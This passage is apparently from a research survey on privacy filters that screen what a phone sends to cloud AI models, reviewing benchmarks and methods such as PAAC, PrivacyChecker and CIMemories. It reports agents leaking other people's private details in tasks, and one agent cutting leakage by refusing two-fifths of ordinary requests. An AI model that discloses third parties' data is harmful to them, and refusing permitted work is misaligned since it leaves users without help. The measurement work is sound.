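The trained rewriter gave the most useful answers of any filter on both sets. On general requests it leaked more often than PAPILLON and Ngong and colleagues' method, but those two used the 8-billion-parameter Llama to rewrite. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they leaked on 38.5 and 19.8 percent of general requests, respectively. So training mainly helps a small model do what a larger one can do with instructions alone. PAPILLON's 3.0 percent leak rate for requests is doubtful, because the same results show it leaking 4.6 percent of all non-essential spans. Both figures can be right only if the few requests that leaked contained many more of these spans than the others.

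The rewriter dropped about 40 percent of the essential spans in general requests, yet 94.3 percent of the final answers matched or beat the unfiltered ones. One reason is that the local model still has the original request and can put missing details back into a letter or a piece of advice. Llama also did well on these requests without help from the cloud. Some of the spans labeled essential may not have been personal details. The rules generally allow one or two essential attributes per request, but the general set averages 3.94 essential spans, so the lists probably include words that describe the task.

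Under Huang and colleagues' own rule, a span is unnecessary if the answer is just as good without it. The 40 percent loss therefore partly reflects over-removal and partly reflects labels that mark too many spans as necessary. The loss would matter more for Ana, because if the rewriter dropped her neighbourhood, the cloud model would return dentists in the wrong places and her phone couldn't correct the list afterwards.

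The gap is larger on the medical questions, where lost clues can't easily be replaced. The rewriter's 66.7 percent is below GPT-4o's 79.5 percent with the full question.

Presidio, the redaction tool, did surprisingly well on the medical set, leaking less than the trained rewriter and keeping more of the essential spans. It also led to more correct answers than the rewriter did with either of the two other local models, partly because GPT-4o wrote Presidio's final answers. Presidio can remove only the categories it recognises, so the irrelevant details that GPT-4o added to the exam questions probably belonged mostly to those categories. The rewriter's low leak rate on this set is therefore weak evidence that it learned to judge context. The general set provides better evidence, because Presidio leaked on 89.6 percent of those requests.

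### Leaks and inventions that a judge model found

Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to check the rewrites for problems that word matching could miss. It found some kind of leak in 68.4 percent of the trained rewriter's output, compared with 70.4 percent for Ngong and colleagues' method, 76.4 percent for PAPILLON and 86.2 percent for Presidio. In 23.0 percent of the rewrites, a sensitive detail survived almost word for word. In 39.6 percent, it flagged several details that together might identify someone, a risk that the reward doesn't measure.

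These figures are far above the 8.0 and 4.2 percent in the table because the word matching counted only spans on the non-essential list, while the judge treated that list as a hint and could flag any sensitive detail, including ones the task needed. For example, one user asked how to tell a partner about their father's schizophrenia, and also mentioned being out of work and running through savings. The rewrite dropped the unemployment and the shrinking savings but kept the father's diagnosis. This is a success under the labels, but a judge could reasonably call it a leak.

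The true rate of unnecessary disclosure probably lies between the two results. GPT-4o-mini is a small model and may have flagged too much, but it applied the same standard to every system, and the trained rewriter did only 2 points better than Ngong and colleagues' untrained method. GPT-4o-mini rated 11.2 percent of the trained rewriter's output as both highly useful and low in risk, slightly less than Presidio's 14.8 percent.

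The judge also found that 6.6 percent of the rewrites contained a sensitive detail that wasn't in the original request, compared with 9.2 percent for PAPILLON. In Huang and colleagues' example, the rewrite of a question about a child who suddenly turned pale adds a pet Chihuahua. The rewrite also refers to an ECG "on the next page", which the printed question doesn't mention, so the model may have worked from a longer version that included the dog. If so, the model leaked that detail rather than inventing it. Invented details don't reveal anything true about the user, but they can mislead the cloud model, and the provider may store them as facts.

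### Where the labels come from

The rewriter learned its norm from these labels, nearly all of which language models produced or checked. For the synthetic requests, the labels followed the researchers' rules about which tasks need which attributes. GPT-4o could recover the intended split from the message, but that doesn't show the split was right. Huang and colleagues mention agreement with human judgements but give no figure for it. Ngong and colleagues' study offers some support for such labels, since 90.5 percent of respondents agreed with most or all of a judge model's classifications. But the group was small and judged 20 prompts, and the labels came from a different model.

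The check also made the benchmark easier, because Huang and colleagues removed many of the ambiguous requests when they discarded those on which GPT-4o disagreed with the intended labels. A filter most needs good judgement on ambiguous requests, like the one in which Jane mentions affordable treatment.

The labels have only two values and are based on the assumption that necessity is the right test, so they can't account for a provider's data practices or a promise to a friend. Huang and colleagues admit that their split "necessarily flattens richer CI norms", which can be matters of degree and depend on the recipient, the role and the purpose. They also say that the split doesn't model disputed disclosures or what the recipient later does with the information.

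A trained norm is also harder to inspect than written rules. If the rewriter sends the chemotherapy note, nobody can look up the rule that allowed it, and correcting the mistake requires new examples and more training. The benchmark doesn't directly test Ana's situation, because its requests are messages in which users overshare about themselves and others, while most of Ana's units came from her phone. A rewriter could read her whole draft payload instead of her message, but the payload wouldn't show where each detail came from unless the phone added that information.

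### Placeholders instead of values

Rewriting works poorly when the cloud model has to direct the phone through many steps. If it tells the phone to cancel an order, the phone needs the exact order number, and a paraphrase may have removed it. PAAC, which Yuan and colleagues presented in May 2026, avoids this by sending role labels such as BALANCE and RENT in place of the values. It works in five steps:

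1. The user has a checklist of the kinds of information to hide and can add to it.
2. A 4-billion-parameter model on the device finds matching values and proposes a label for each.
3. A program checks that swapping the values back in restores the original text. If it doesn't, the program keeps only the pairs whose values really occur in the text. It stores the pairs in a table that it can add to but not delete from, so a value stays hidden in later steps.
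4. The cloud model plans the next action using the labels.
5. The device puts the real values back, runs the action and summarises the result. The summary goes through the same masking before the cloud model receives it.

The steps from planning onwards repeat until both models mark the task as finished, up to a maximum of ten rounds. The language model only proposes what to hide, and ordinary code makes every substitution.

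Yuan and colleagues compared PAAC with an adapted version of PAPILLON and with Gemini 3 Flash behind a filter that used fixed patterns and a name detector. Two of the three tests simulate customer service, one for an airline and one for a shop. The third, GAIA, consists of open-ended questions that require research. The table shows the results under the strictest privacy settings. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share of private values that reached the cloud.

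| | PAAC | Gemini with fixed patterns | PAPILLON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% / 15.7% | 66.7% / 49.9% | 54.7% / 94.4% |
| Shop | 58.5% / 16.2% | 28.4% / 51.5% | 39.8% / 95.5% |
| GAIA | 31.7% / 20.0% | 23.3% / 15.1% | 35.0% / 86.7% |

PAAC has a clear advantage on the shop tasks. On the airline tasks, it leaked much less than the fixed patterns, with about the same success rate. The GAIA results are less certain because they cover only 20 questions. A version of PAAC that lets the cloud model explore several plans in parallel completed 60.0 percent of them, with 21.0 percent leakage. PAPILLON leaked far more than in its own tests, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of hiding every value while preserving what the tools need.

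Hiding values still reduced the share of shop tasks PAAC completed, from 89.8 percent with no masking to 58.5 percent under the strictest settings.

Yuan and colleagues also prove a simple limit on all filters that first find sensitive values and then disguise them. If r is the share of sensitive values that the first step finds, then

expected leaks ≥ (1 − r) × expected number of sensitive values.

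If requests contain ten values on average, a filter that finds 90 percent of them will leak at least one per request on average, however well it disguises the rest. PAAC's success at finding values varied widely. In puzzles about family relationships, it hid every name, while fixed patterns missed 39.4 percent. In general-knowledge questions, where the checklist required hiding ordinary things such as watermelon seeds, PAAC missed 42.0 percent, while fixed patterns missed 6.3 percent.

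PAAC replaces values that fit the categories on its checklist, whether or not the task needs them. This resembles ordinary redaction, although a language model can recognise more categories and the labels make removal less harmful. But if PAAC turned "Mum chemo Thurs" into RELATIVE, TREATMENT and DAY, the labels would still reveal to the cloud model that someone in Ana's family was having treatment. Yuan and colleagues treat such information as necessary for planning and exclude it from what PAAC protects.

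The design also relies on suitable tools. Yuan and colleagues note that a cloud model can't plan a trip from its own knowledge if it doesn't know the destination, so the device needs search or map tools. With a tool that searches for dentists, PAAC could help Ana after all. The cloud model would plan a search using LOCATION and INSURER, and her phone would fill in both. The company running the search tool would then receive her exact address, unless another filter on the phone made it less specific first.

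## How reliably language models judge appropriate disclosure

PrivScope and the trained rewriter both rely on a language model to judge what to send, but their tests covered only searches and single messages. Other researchers have tested such judgement on emails, calendars, group photos and stored memories. Their studies often mix three abilities. The first is knowing, when asked, that a dental practice doesn't need to hear about the chemotherapy of Ana's mother. The second is leaving the chemotherapy out of a message to the practice when nobody has raised the question. The third is doing either of these with a model small enough to run on a phone. Premise 3 requires the small model, but how much of the other two abilities it requires depends on how designers build the governor.

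### Early tests

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) introduced ConfAIde, a benchmark that compares models' judgements with people's. GPT-4's ratings of how sensitive a type of information is in isolation had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.10 for stories in which the model had to keep track of who knew a secret. Far stronger models have replaced GPT-4, but researchers still use the stories.

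*PrivacyLens* (2024) tested separately whether models know a privacy norm and whether they act on it. It turned 493 short descriptions of information flows into stories, and then into tasks for an agent with tools. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often behaved differently in these tasks than their answers to direct questions suggested, and that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B leaked sensitive information in more than a quarter of interactions.

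Two designs from 2024 were meant to close that gap. AirGapAgent, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, uses a separate model to select the data a task requires, so the model that talks to outsiders never receives the rest. This separation still worked when an outsider invented a reason to ask for more. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' form-filling assistants write the parameters of a flow on an "information flow card" before deciding whether to share something, which worked well with the strongest models of the time. Newer tools combine the two ideas.

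### Knowing a norm when asked

Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) on 97 scenarios, each involving an item that concerns several people, such as a group photo or a shared calendar entry. Six of the models recognised in more than 90 percent of cases that the item belonged to more than one person. The models were worse at identifying those people. None identified the main subject more than about 77 percent of the time, and the three smallest Qwen models correctly listed the other people in only 54 to 68 percent of cases. A governor has to work out whose treatment "Mum chemo Thurs" refers to before it can apply a norm about other people's health.

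The models also had to judge whether sharing the item would be appropriate. Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters were right 91 to 96 percent of the time, and those with 1.5 to 7 billion were right 60 to 71 percent of the time. But the correct answer was always "no", so a model that always said "no" would have had a perfect score. The smallest model may have done roughly that. In a repeat with 17 new scenarios, it was right on every appropriateness question, where the answer was "no", and wrong on every shared-ownership question, where the answer was "yes". A governor with this habit would protect Ana's mother's information, but it would also withhold the details needed to find Ana a dentist.

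In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity, rather than the answers, of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the researchers' own test sentences, the classifier separated appropriate flows from inappropriate ones almost perfectly. Yet one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, disclosed private information in 42.5 percent of 200 role-play scenarios. Sharing was appropriate in half of the scenarios, so if leaks could occur only in the other half, the model leaked in 85 of those 100.

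Wang and colleagues conclude that the models encode the norm but don't follow it. They are probably right, but "almost perfectly" overstates how well the models encode it. Wang and colleagues generated the test sentences from templates, so the classifier could have relied on recurring words. On ConfAIde's scenarios, it scored at most 0.84, where 0.5 is chance.

Wang and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal activity as it wrote, pushing it in three directions, one each for the information type, the recipient and the transmission principle. Leaks in the role-play scenarios fell from 42.5 to 5 percent. A phone maker could do the same with its own on-device model. The method worked less well when they added directions for the sender and the subject, and with Llama 2 leakage rose from 52 to 88 percent. They argue that these two parameters don't directly determine whether a flow is appropriate.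 Under Nissenbaum's theory they do, and in the chemotherapy taxi example the verdict depended on who the patient was.

### Acting across a user's apps

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 computer-use agents, which operate a person's apps for them, in 117 scenarios. Each scenario has a simulated set of apps (messenger, calendar, maps, to-do list, code editor and shop), an everyday request and a recipient. It also lists which items the agent's message must include and which it must leave out. Some scenarios place a private item next to the one the user wants. Others use a vague request such as "summarise my list", or involve content that suits one recipient but not another. A message counts as a leak if it includes any forbidden item.

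The table gives results for six of the agents, in percent. The last column leaves out the scenarios that an agent refused.

| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it tried the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 41.9 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 15.4 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 74.4 | 67.5 | 2.6 | 69.3 |
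| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 64.1 | 82.9 | 2.6 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the message needed, but it also leaked the most. GPT-5.4 had a low leak rate partly because it refused two-fifths of the requests.

These rates are much higher than a user would encounter in practice. Goel and Gurevych used a search program that kept scenarios in which other models had leaked, and they advise using the results to rank agents, not to estimate everyday risk. Some of the leaks are also mild. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list, and it sent all twelve. Four of them were forbidden, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. Nora didn't need to know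 about them, but few people would call this a serious breach of privacy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed a plainly serious breach in another run, when it put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague.

In the main test, the agents received the apps' contents as text, but Goel and Gurevych also had the two Claude models operate the apps themselves. Opus leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message, and Sonnet in 8 of 10. The samples are small, but they give no sign that the problem disappears in a working interface.

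### Deciding before writing

Simple instructions greatly reduced leakage. Goel and Gurevych gave three of the agents a rubric with four points: necessity, recipient appropriateness, source isolation and voice neutrality. Average leakage on the tasks the agents attempted fell from 51.7 to 15.8 percent. Telling the agents to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing reduced it to 16.2 percent, and telling them to use only the fields the task required reduced it to 19.0 percent. With all three instructions, the agents also included the required items more often, so they did not reduce leakage just by saying less. DeepSeek's leak rate without any instructions was 92.4 percent in this test but 85.1 percent in the main one, so the small differences between the three instructions mean little.

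Goel and Gurevych also tested a separate model that redacted each message before the agent sent it. Leakage across all tasks fell from 37.7 to 10.2 percent, but the share of messages that included everything required fell from 63.3 to 22.5 percent. They attribute this to the filter not knowing the task. A governor is also a separate filter, so this is a good reason to give it the subtask, as AirGapAgent did with its minimizing model. The result doesn't show how well a separate filter would do if it knew the subtask.

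Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes two other methods. PrivacyChecker instructs a model to list every information flow in a planned action, specify all five of Nissenbaum's parameters for each flow, and then allow or withhold the flow with a reason. It builds on the same idea as the flow cards but covers an agent's actions in general. On PrivacyLens, it reduced leakage from 33.1 to 8.3 percent for GPT-4o and from 36.1 to 7.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, without reducing either model's ability to complete the tasks.

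Microsoft then turned PrivacyLens into live tasks with working tools such as Gmail. With a general instruction to be discreet, OpenAI's o3 model leaked information in 17.4 percent of the original two-tool tasks and 24.3 percent of the live ones. PrivacyChecker reduced these rates to 7.3 and 6.7 percent. It helped less in more complicated live tasks with three tools, where leakage fell from 28.6 to 16.7 percent.

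The second method builds the judgement into the model. Microsoft first prompted models to reason, before answering, about which details a task needs. It then trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing the task with appropriate information and penalising them for disclosing the rest. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* reports that the training used only about 700 synthetic examples. The table shows PrivacyLens results, with leakage in percent and helpfulness out of 3.

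| Model | Leakage: original | With reasoning | With training | Helpfulness: original | With reasoning | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.3 | 44.8 | 33.7 | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 21.3 | 18.5 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52.9 | 42.8 | 33.9 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training reduced leakage by about a third in three of the models, but they still leaked in roughly a third of cases. It did not reduce leakage in Llama, which already leaked the least and was the least helpful. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) also objects that this kind of training equates privacy with keeping strings or attributes from a prepared list out of the output.

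The methods that worked best all make the model answer a question about disclosure before it acts. A governor does this by design, so the leak rates of agents that aren't made to do this probably overstate how often it would leak. Its success depends more on whether its model answers the question correctly and consistently.

### What models do with stored facts

As a phone stores more about its owner, there is more to withhold. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle this, using ten fictional people, each with about 147 stored facts about matters such as health, money and relationships. The model receives all of a person's facts and writes messages for about 46 purposes, such as applying for a bank loan. On average, a message needs 7 of the facts and should leave out 84. The benchmark ignores the rest, which are ambiguous. GPT-5 labelled which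 facts each message should include or leave out while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and a label counts only if all three agree.

The model gets five attempts at each message, and a stored fact counts as a violation if the model discloses it in any attempt at a message where it doesn't belong. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 25.1 percent and included 56.6 percent of the facts its messages needed. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, at 14.8 percent, but included only 44 percent of the necessary facts. Qwen 3 32B had the highest violation rate, at 69.1 percent.

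GPT-5 usually chose the right subject area but often chose the wrong details within it. In messages to a university's financial aid office, it included 81.7 percent of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3 percent of those the office didn't. The same difficulty arises for a governor with Ana's insurer and her member number, because both belong to the same subject area.

When GPT-5 was instructed to put privacy first, it committed fewer violations but left out more of the necessary facts. Goel and Gurevych's agents, given a fairly similar instruction, committed fewer violations and left out fewer necessary facts, so newer models or different tasks may explain the difference. Violations rose as Mireshghallah and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the memory, even though the necessary facts stayed the same. PrivScope's guard on stored material should help limit this increase, because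 most stored facts never reach the cloud model.

The benchmark has weaknesses. It scored GPT-5 against GPT-5's own labels, and it counted a fact as disclosed only if the message contained the full value, so it missed hints. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the released dataset has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

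### The same flow in different words

A model may also change its verdict on a flow when the question is reworded. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, measured this *prompt sensitivity* with 6,912 scenarios about connected devices, such as a fitness tracker that shares its owner's data. They used ChatGPT to paraphrase the question in ten ways and listed the five possible answers, from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable", in three orders. With the original wording, this made 33 versions of each scenario. They turned off the models' random variation, so any change in the verdict came from the wording or the order.

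Answers from six versions of the open model Tulu 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, varied considerably when the questions were paraphrased, while GPT-4o-mini's varied much less. Changing the order of the answer options affected every model to some extent. These models are old, but the problem has persisted in newer tests. Hussain and colleagues asked each question in five ways and still found that answers to questions about other people's information were highly sensitive to wording.

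Shvartzshnaider and Duddu kept only the scenarios in which most versions of the question produced the same verdict. Researchers can discard the other scenarios, but Ana's phone must either send or withhold every unit. The phone could ask its model about each unit in several ways and withhold the unit if the answers conflict. But PrivScope needed about two seconds on a laptop to judge all the units once, so judging them with eleven phrasings in a row would take more than 20 seconds. The phone would also withhold the most debatable units, some of which the search may need.

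Even identical wording doesn't guarantee identical results when a model runs with its usual random variation. In the CIMemories tests, GPT-5 violated 9.6 percent of the stored facts when it wrote each of 40 messages once, and 25.1 percent when it wrote each of them five times. If it had leaked the same facts every time, the figure would have stayed at 9.6 percent. If every fact had had the same independent chance of leaking in each round, it would have reached

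1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵ = 0.396, or 39.6 percent.

The actual figure lies between the two, so some facts were more likely to leak than others, but which ones leaked depended partly on chance. If Ana repeats a request because she didn't like the first list of dentists, her phone may disclose something it withheld the first time. Turning off random variation would prevent this for an identical payload, but not if she rephrased her request or the controller worded the subtask differently.

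Some of the inconsistency comes from missing facts rather than from the model. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (2025) found that adding missing context to a scenario made models' judgments more accurate, by up to 22.3 percent on one measure, and less sensitive to wording. If the working state recorded who told Ana about an illness and on what terms, her phone's judgments would probably be better informed and more consistent. Fixed rules would remove only part of the inconsistency, since a model would usually still label the units.

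### Models small enough for a phone

There is little evidence about models as small as Apple's 3-billion-parameter one. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model judged appropriateness correctly about 70 percent of the time, on a question whose correct answer was always "no". It identified the recipient correctly only about 40 percent of the time, but this matters less for a governor, because the recipient is already known to be the cloud model.

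The most encouraging result comes from *It Takes Two* (2026), which trained a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on CIMemories. After 48 tasks, the original model had inappropriately disclosed about 26 percent of the facts. Microsoft's training method reduced this to about 21 percent, and the paper's own method reduced it to less than 5 percent. A small model can therefore learn to withhold much more than it does by default. But these figures measure only inappropriate disclosure, which a model can also reduce by leaving out facts that a message needs.

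Size explains only part of the difference between models. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found that performance improved with size, then levelled off. The choice of local model also made little difference to what an attacker could recover from PrivScope's payloads, probably because fixed rules did much of the filtering.

Two changes that manufacturers routinely make could also weaken a small model's judgement. Phones run compressed models to save memory, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found that a compressed Tulu 2 model was among the most sensitive to paraphrase. Manufacturers also train models further for particular features. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), even harmless-looking training of this kind can make a model worse at telling which stored facts belong in a message. A phone maker would therefore have to retest the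 governor after every model update.

The evidence supports premise 3 only in part. A small model with training and fixed rules can probably screen out most irrelevant facts about the phone's owner. It is least reliable with other people's information, where mistakes matter most and where it often can't tell whom the information is about. Nearly all of these tests also involve messages to people, such as a landlord or a manager, and the norms for what a cloud model should receive are less settled. To establish the premise, researchers would have to test a compressed model of about 3 billion parameters on everyday payloads for a cloud model. The payloads would need to include both units the model should send and units it should withhold, and each request would need to be worded in several ways.

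## What can be inferred from units that each pass the filter

According to premise 4, a payload is acceptable if each of its units is. Nissenbaum retells a story by Ruth Gavison that shows how this can fail. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then says that he was the priest's first penitent. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that the guest is a murderer.

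The priest named nobody, and the guest said something harmless about himself. Like the priest, Ana's phone leaves out the name when it sends a request for walking routes suitable for someone with Parkinson's disease. This protects Daniel only until another payload supplies his name. If the phone later sends the same provider a request for hotels along that route for Ana and Daniel, the provider can probably work out who is ill.

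### Norms along the data food chain

Nissenbaum calls the general pattern a *data food chain*, in which higher-order facts are derived from lower-order ones. In the 1980s, American officials could compare a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees. Neither list alone revealed fraud, but anyone on both was probably committing it. Statistics later allowed less obvious inferences, as when the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from their purchases.

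Nissenbaum argues that obtaining lower-order data legitimately doesn't entitle a company to use everything it can infer from that data, though companies that make such inferences often assume it does. People may accept that a fitness app has their weight and exercise habits, but they expect a diagnosis of heart disease to be subject to medical confidentiality. That norm still applies when a company infers the diagnosis from other data.

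She doesn't think the stricter norm automatically applies to the lower-order data either. The derived fact has to be evaluated separately, and that evaluation sometimes justifies tighter rules for the data it came from. In 2011, for example, the American government proposed registering people who buy large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, because bombers had used it.

Some data has no meaning that a norm could apply to. Nissenbaum calls mouse clicks, motion-sensor readings and bare GPS coordinates *data primitives*. She compares them to an impression in wet sand, which one person sees as a footprint and a skilled tracker may recognise as an escaped prisoner's. Temperature, light and motion readings can reveal where people are in a building, but a manufacturer of smart lighting and heating controls once insisted that privacy had no place in its design because the system collected only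 those readings. Nissenbaum concedes that her theory can't assess these flows until someone interprets the data. She argues that rival theories only postpone the problem, since their defenders also have to explain why particular data deserves protection.

Ana's phone sends data primitives with every request, such as the time it was sent. Seeam and colleagues assume that the provider can see a payload's metadata, but PrivScope filters only the text. Requests that regularly arrive at four in the morning might suggest night shifts or insomnia, and few people have a norm about who may know when a phone sends a message.

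### Clues in ordinary requests

Even a unit with a clear meaning can reveal information that its label doesn't cover. A low-sodium meal is a food preference, but it also hints at high blood pressure. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such hints appear in models' replies. Five recent models answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals for fictional users. Each user's stored memories pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy or a religion. Another model read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the user.

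The researchers instructed the models to share only the personal details the recipient needed. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then named the attribute in less than 1 percent of cases, but the guesser still identified it in 16 to 25 percent. These figures exclude the rate of correct guesses for users without the sensitive memories. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason didn't consistently help.

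The test was strict, since a case counted as a leak if any of five replies gave the attribute away. Some of the hints were also fairly obvious, because only the attribute's name and its variants counted as direct disclosure. A reply that mentioned carrying insulin on board, for example, counted as an inference.

None of the scored tasks required the sensitive memories, so a governor that judged need perfectly could have prevented most of these leaks by withholding those memories from the model. A task that needs every unit is a harder test of Premise 4.

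### Twenty people in a city of 200,000

Suppose Ana needs a specialist, and her payload contains her city, her insurer, her condition and the hours when she is free. The city has 200,000 people. Of these, 5 percent have her insurer, 2 percent have the condition, and 10 percent are free at those hours. If the traits are independent, the number of people who fit is

200,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 20.

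| What the provider learns besides the city | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Insurer | 10,000 |
| Condition | 4,000 |
| Free hours | 20,000 |
| Insurer and free hours | 1,000 |
| Condition and free hours | 400 |
| Insurer and condition | 200 |
| All three | 20 |

Each unit alone leaves Ana among thousands of people, so a filter that checks units one at a time would pass all three. Her exposure comes from the combination, because removing any one unit makes the group at least ten times larger. Premise 4 is therefore false even for a single payload.

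Real traits are often related. More than 20 people will fit if the condition mostly affects old people and the insurer mostly covers them, and fewer will if the insurer mainly covers the young. Adding a neighbourhood with a twentieth of the city's population would reduce the expected number from 20 to one. Such combinations often remain after filtering, as they did with the trained rewriter from *Need to Know*.

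The size of the group matters when the provider doesn't know who is asking. If Ana has signed in, the provider already knows who she is, and the danger is what it can infer about her by combining the units. Stanford Law School's *Context Stewardship* gives the example of an assistant with permission to read a company's code repository, calendars and internal wiki. It notices that an engineer is contributing less code, has several midday appointments marked "personal", and has looked up the rules on share vesting and non-compete agreements. It infers that the engineer may be about to leave. The assistant's permissions covered reading each source but not drawing that conclusion.

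The essay proposes that organisations write down which inferences an AI system may draw from each combination of sources, but acknowledges that nobody could foresee every inference from fifteen sources. Even Ana's seven units form 120 combinations of two or more. An employer can impose such rules on its own assistant, but Ana's phone controls only what it sends, not what the provider infers from it.

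One of Seeam and colleagues' design goals is to assess sensitivity over the whole payload. However, PrivScope chooses the level of detail for each type of unit separately, and it sends the insurer's name in full whatever else is in the payload. In this example, it would probably keep Ana's free hours on the phone because they aren't necessary for the search, which would leave 200 people.

### Refining one detail and releasing several

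Seeam and colleagues do consider what happens when a phone reveals a detail in stages. Suppose it sends Ana's region, gets a useless list, tries her city, and finally sends her neighbourhood. The neighbourhood implies the city, and the city implies the region. The provider therefore learns nothing more about where she lives than it would have learned from the neighbourhood alone. It also learns that the vaguer versions didn't work, but this reveals no further personal detail. In symbols,

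N ⊂ C ⊂ R, so R ∩ C ∩ N = N,

where R, C and N are the sets of people in the region, the city and the neighbourhood. The symbol ⊂ means "is contained in" and ∩ means "people who belong to both".

The argument holds when each set lies inside the previous one, but details from different tasks usually don't nest like this. Suppose Ana's phone sends the same provider three requests in one week, all for places in her city: an optician who takes her insurance, a pharmacy that stocks the drug for her condition, and a class at the hours when she is free. The most revealing request alone narrows the candidates to 4,000 people. If the provider can link all three, it can narrow them to 20, the same number as if the phone had sent everything at once. Seeam and colleagues' claim is about refining details within one delegation, so this example doesn't refute it. But the example shows that the argument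 doesn't establish a limit on what a provider learns over several tasks.

Even when two details are of the same type, one may not be a more general version of the other. Ana's home and office neighbourhoods are both locations, but few people live in one and work in the other. Symptoms have no fixed scale from general to specific, so the local model might describe the same complaint as a "dental concern" one day and "facial pain" the next, and the two descriptions together reveal more than either one.

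When details differ only in how specific they are, the provider keeps the most specific version it has received. If a taxi search once required Ana's exact address, sending the same company only her city afterwards does not hide the address. PrivScope's published procedure has no step that checks what the provider already has.

### How quickly a record builds up

The evidence on accumulation is mixed. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examined 970 scripted exchanges in systems of several AI agents. It counted 311 first-time disclosures in one group of channels, about 60 percent of them between the first and third turns. The total kept rising up to the twentieth turn, but later turns added little. When an agent was asked to confirm something, the turn produced a disclosure about 26 percent of the time, compared with at most 2.7 percent for any other kind of turn.

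Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, found that disclosure built up over a longer period. They simulated 300 users, with traits taken from American census records, who each had 80 conversations with an assistant. In one of two versions, the assistant could consult summaries of earlier conversations. By the later conversations, the record revealed more about users in that version, and the gap generally grew.

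The cause was a loop in which the assistant mentioned or assumed something from an earlier conversation, the user confirmed it or let it pass, and the next summary recorded it. When Kaneko and colleagues removed the assistant's mentions of an attribute, later disclosures fell about twice as much as the effect on the user's next message would predict. Telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory, and the answers kept most of their improvement in quality.

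Refusals to answer also revealed information. In a version where users had to avoid stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those with it, and the model's guesses shifted towards "not covered" after a refusal. A governor that withheld Ana's insurer only when the answer was embarrassing would reveal information in a similar way. To avoid this, it should decide based on the task and the type of information, not the particular value.

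### What the task itself discloses

Seeam and colleagues don't count information as over-disclosed if the task itself implies it. A search for a dentist reveals little, since nearly everyone needs one. But the exemption also covers a search for a fertility clinic or an HIV specialist, where the task may be the most sensitive fact in the payload.

Tasks, like other details, can also reveal more together than they do separately. Searches for an oncologist, a wig shop and a lawyer who writes wills could each pass the filter, but together they suggest a serious illness. The provider could infer this without receiving any of the user's stored facts.

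### Sending a substitute problem

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Without Telling*, try to hide the task as well. In their example, a health authority has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even with placeholders for the hospitals' names and all the quantities, the request could reveal that an emergency is developing. Their system, PriCon, sends the cloud model a different problem whose solution the device can translate back. It works in four steps:

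1. The local model restates the task as mathematics. The device must divide a limited stock among groups with different demands and priorities so that the weighted cost of shortages is as low as possible.
2. To hide the kind of calculation too, it turns the allocation into a search for the cheapest path through a graph. Each hospital becomes a layer, and each point in a layer records how many units the authority has allocated so far. The cost of moving to the next layer is the cost of the shortage at that hospital.
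3. It presents the path search as a story about routing data through a communication network, then checks that the story doesn't give away the original task and that the device can translate the answer back.
4. The cloud model explains how to find the cheapest route. The device applies the method to the real numbers and converts the route into an allocation.

In Wang and colleagues' example, three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, but only 10 are available. The running total along the lowest-weight path is 6, 8 and then 10, so the hospitals receive 6, 2 and 2 units.

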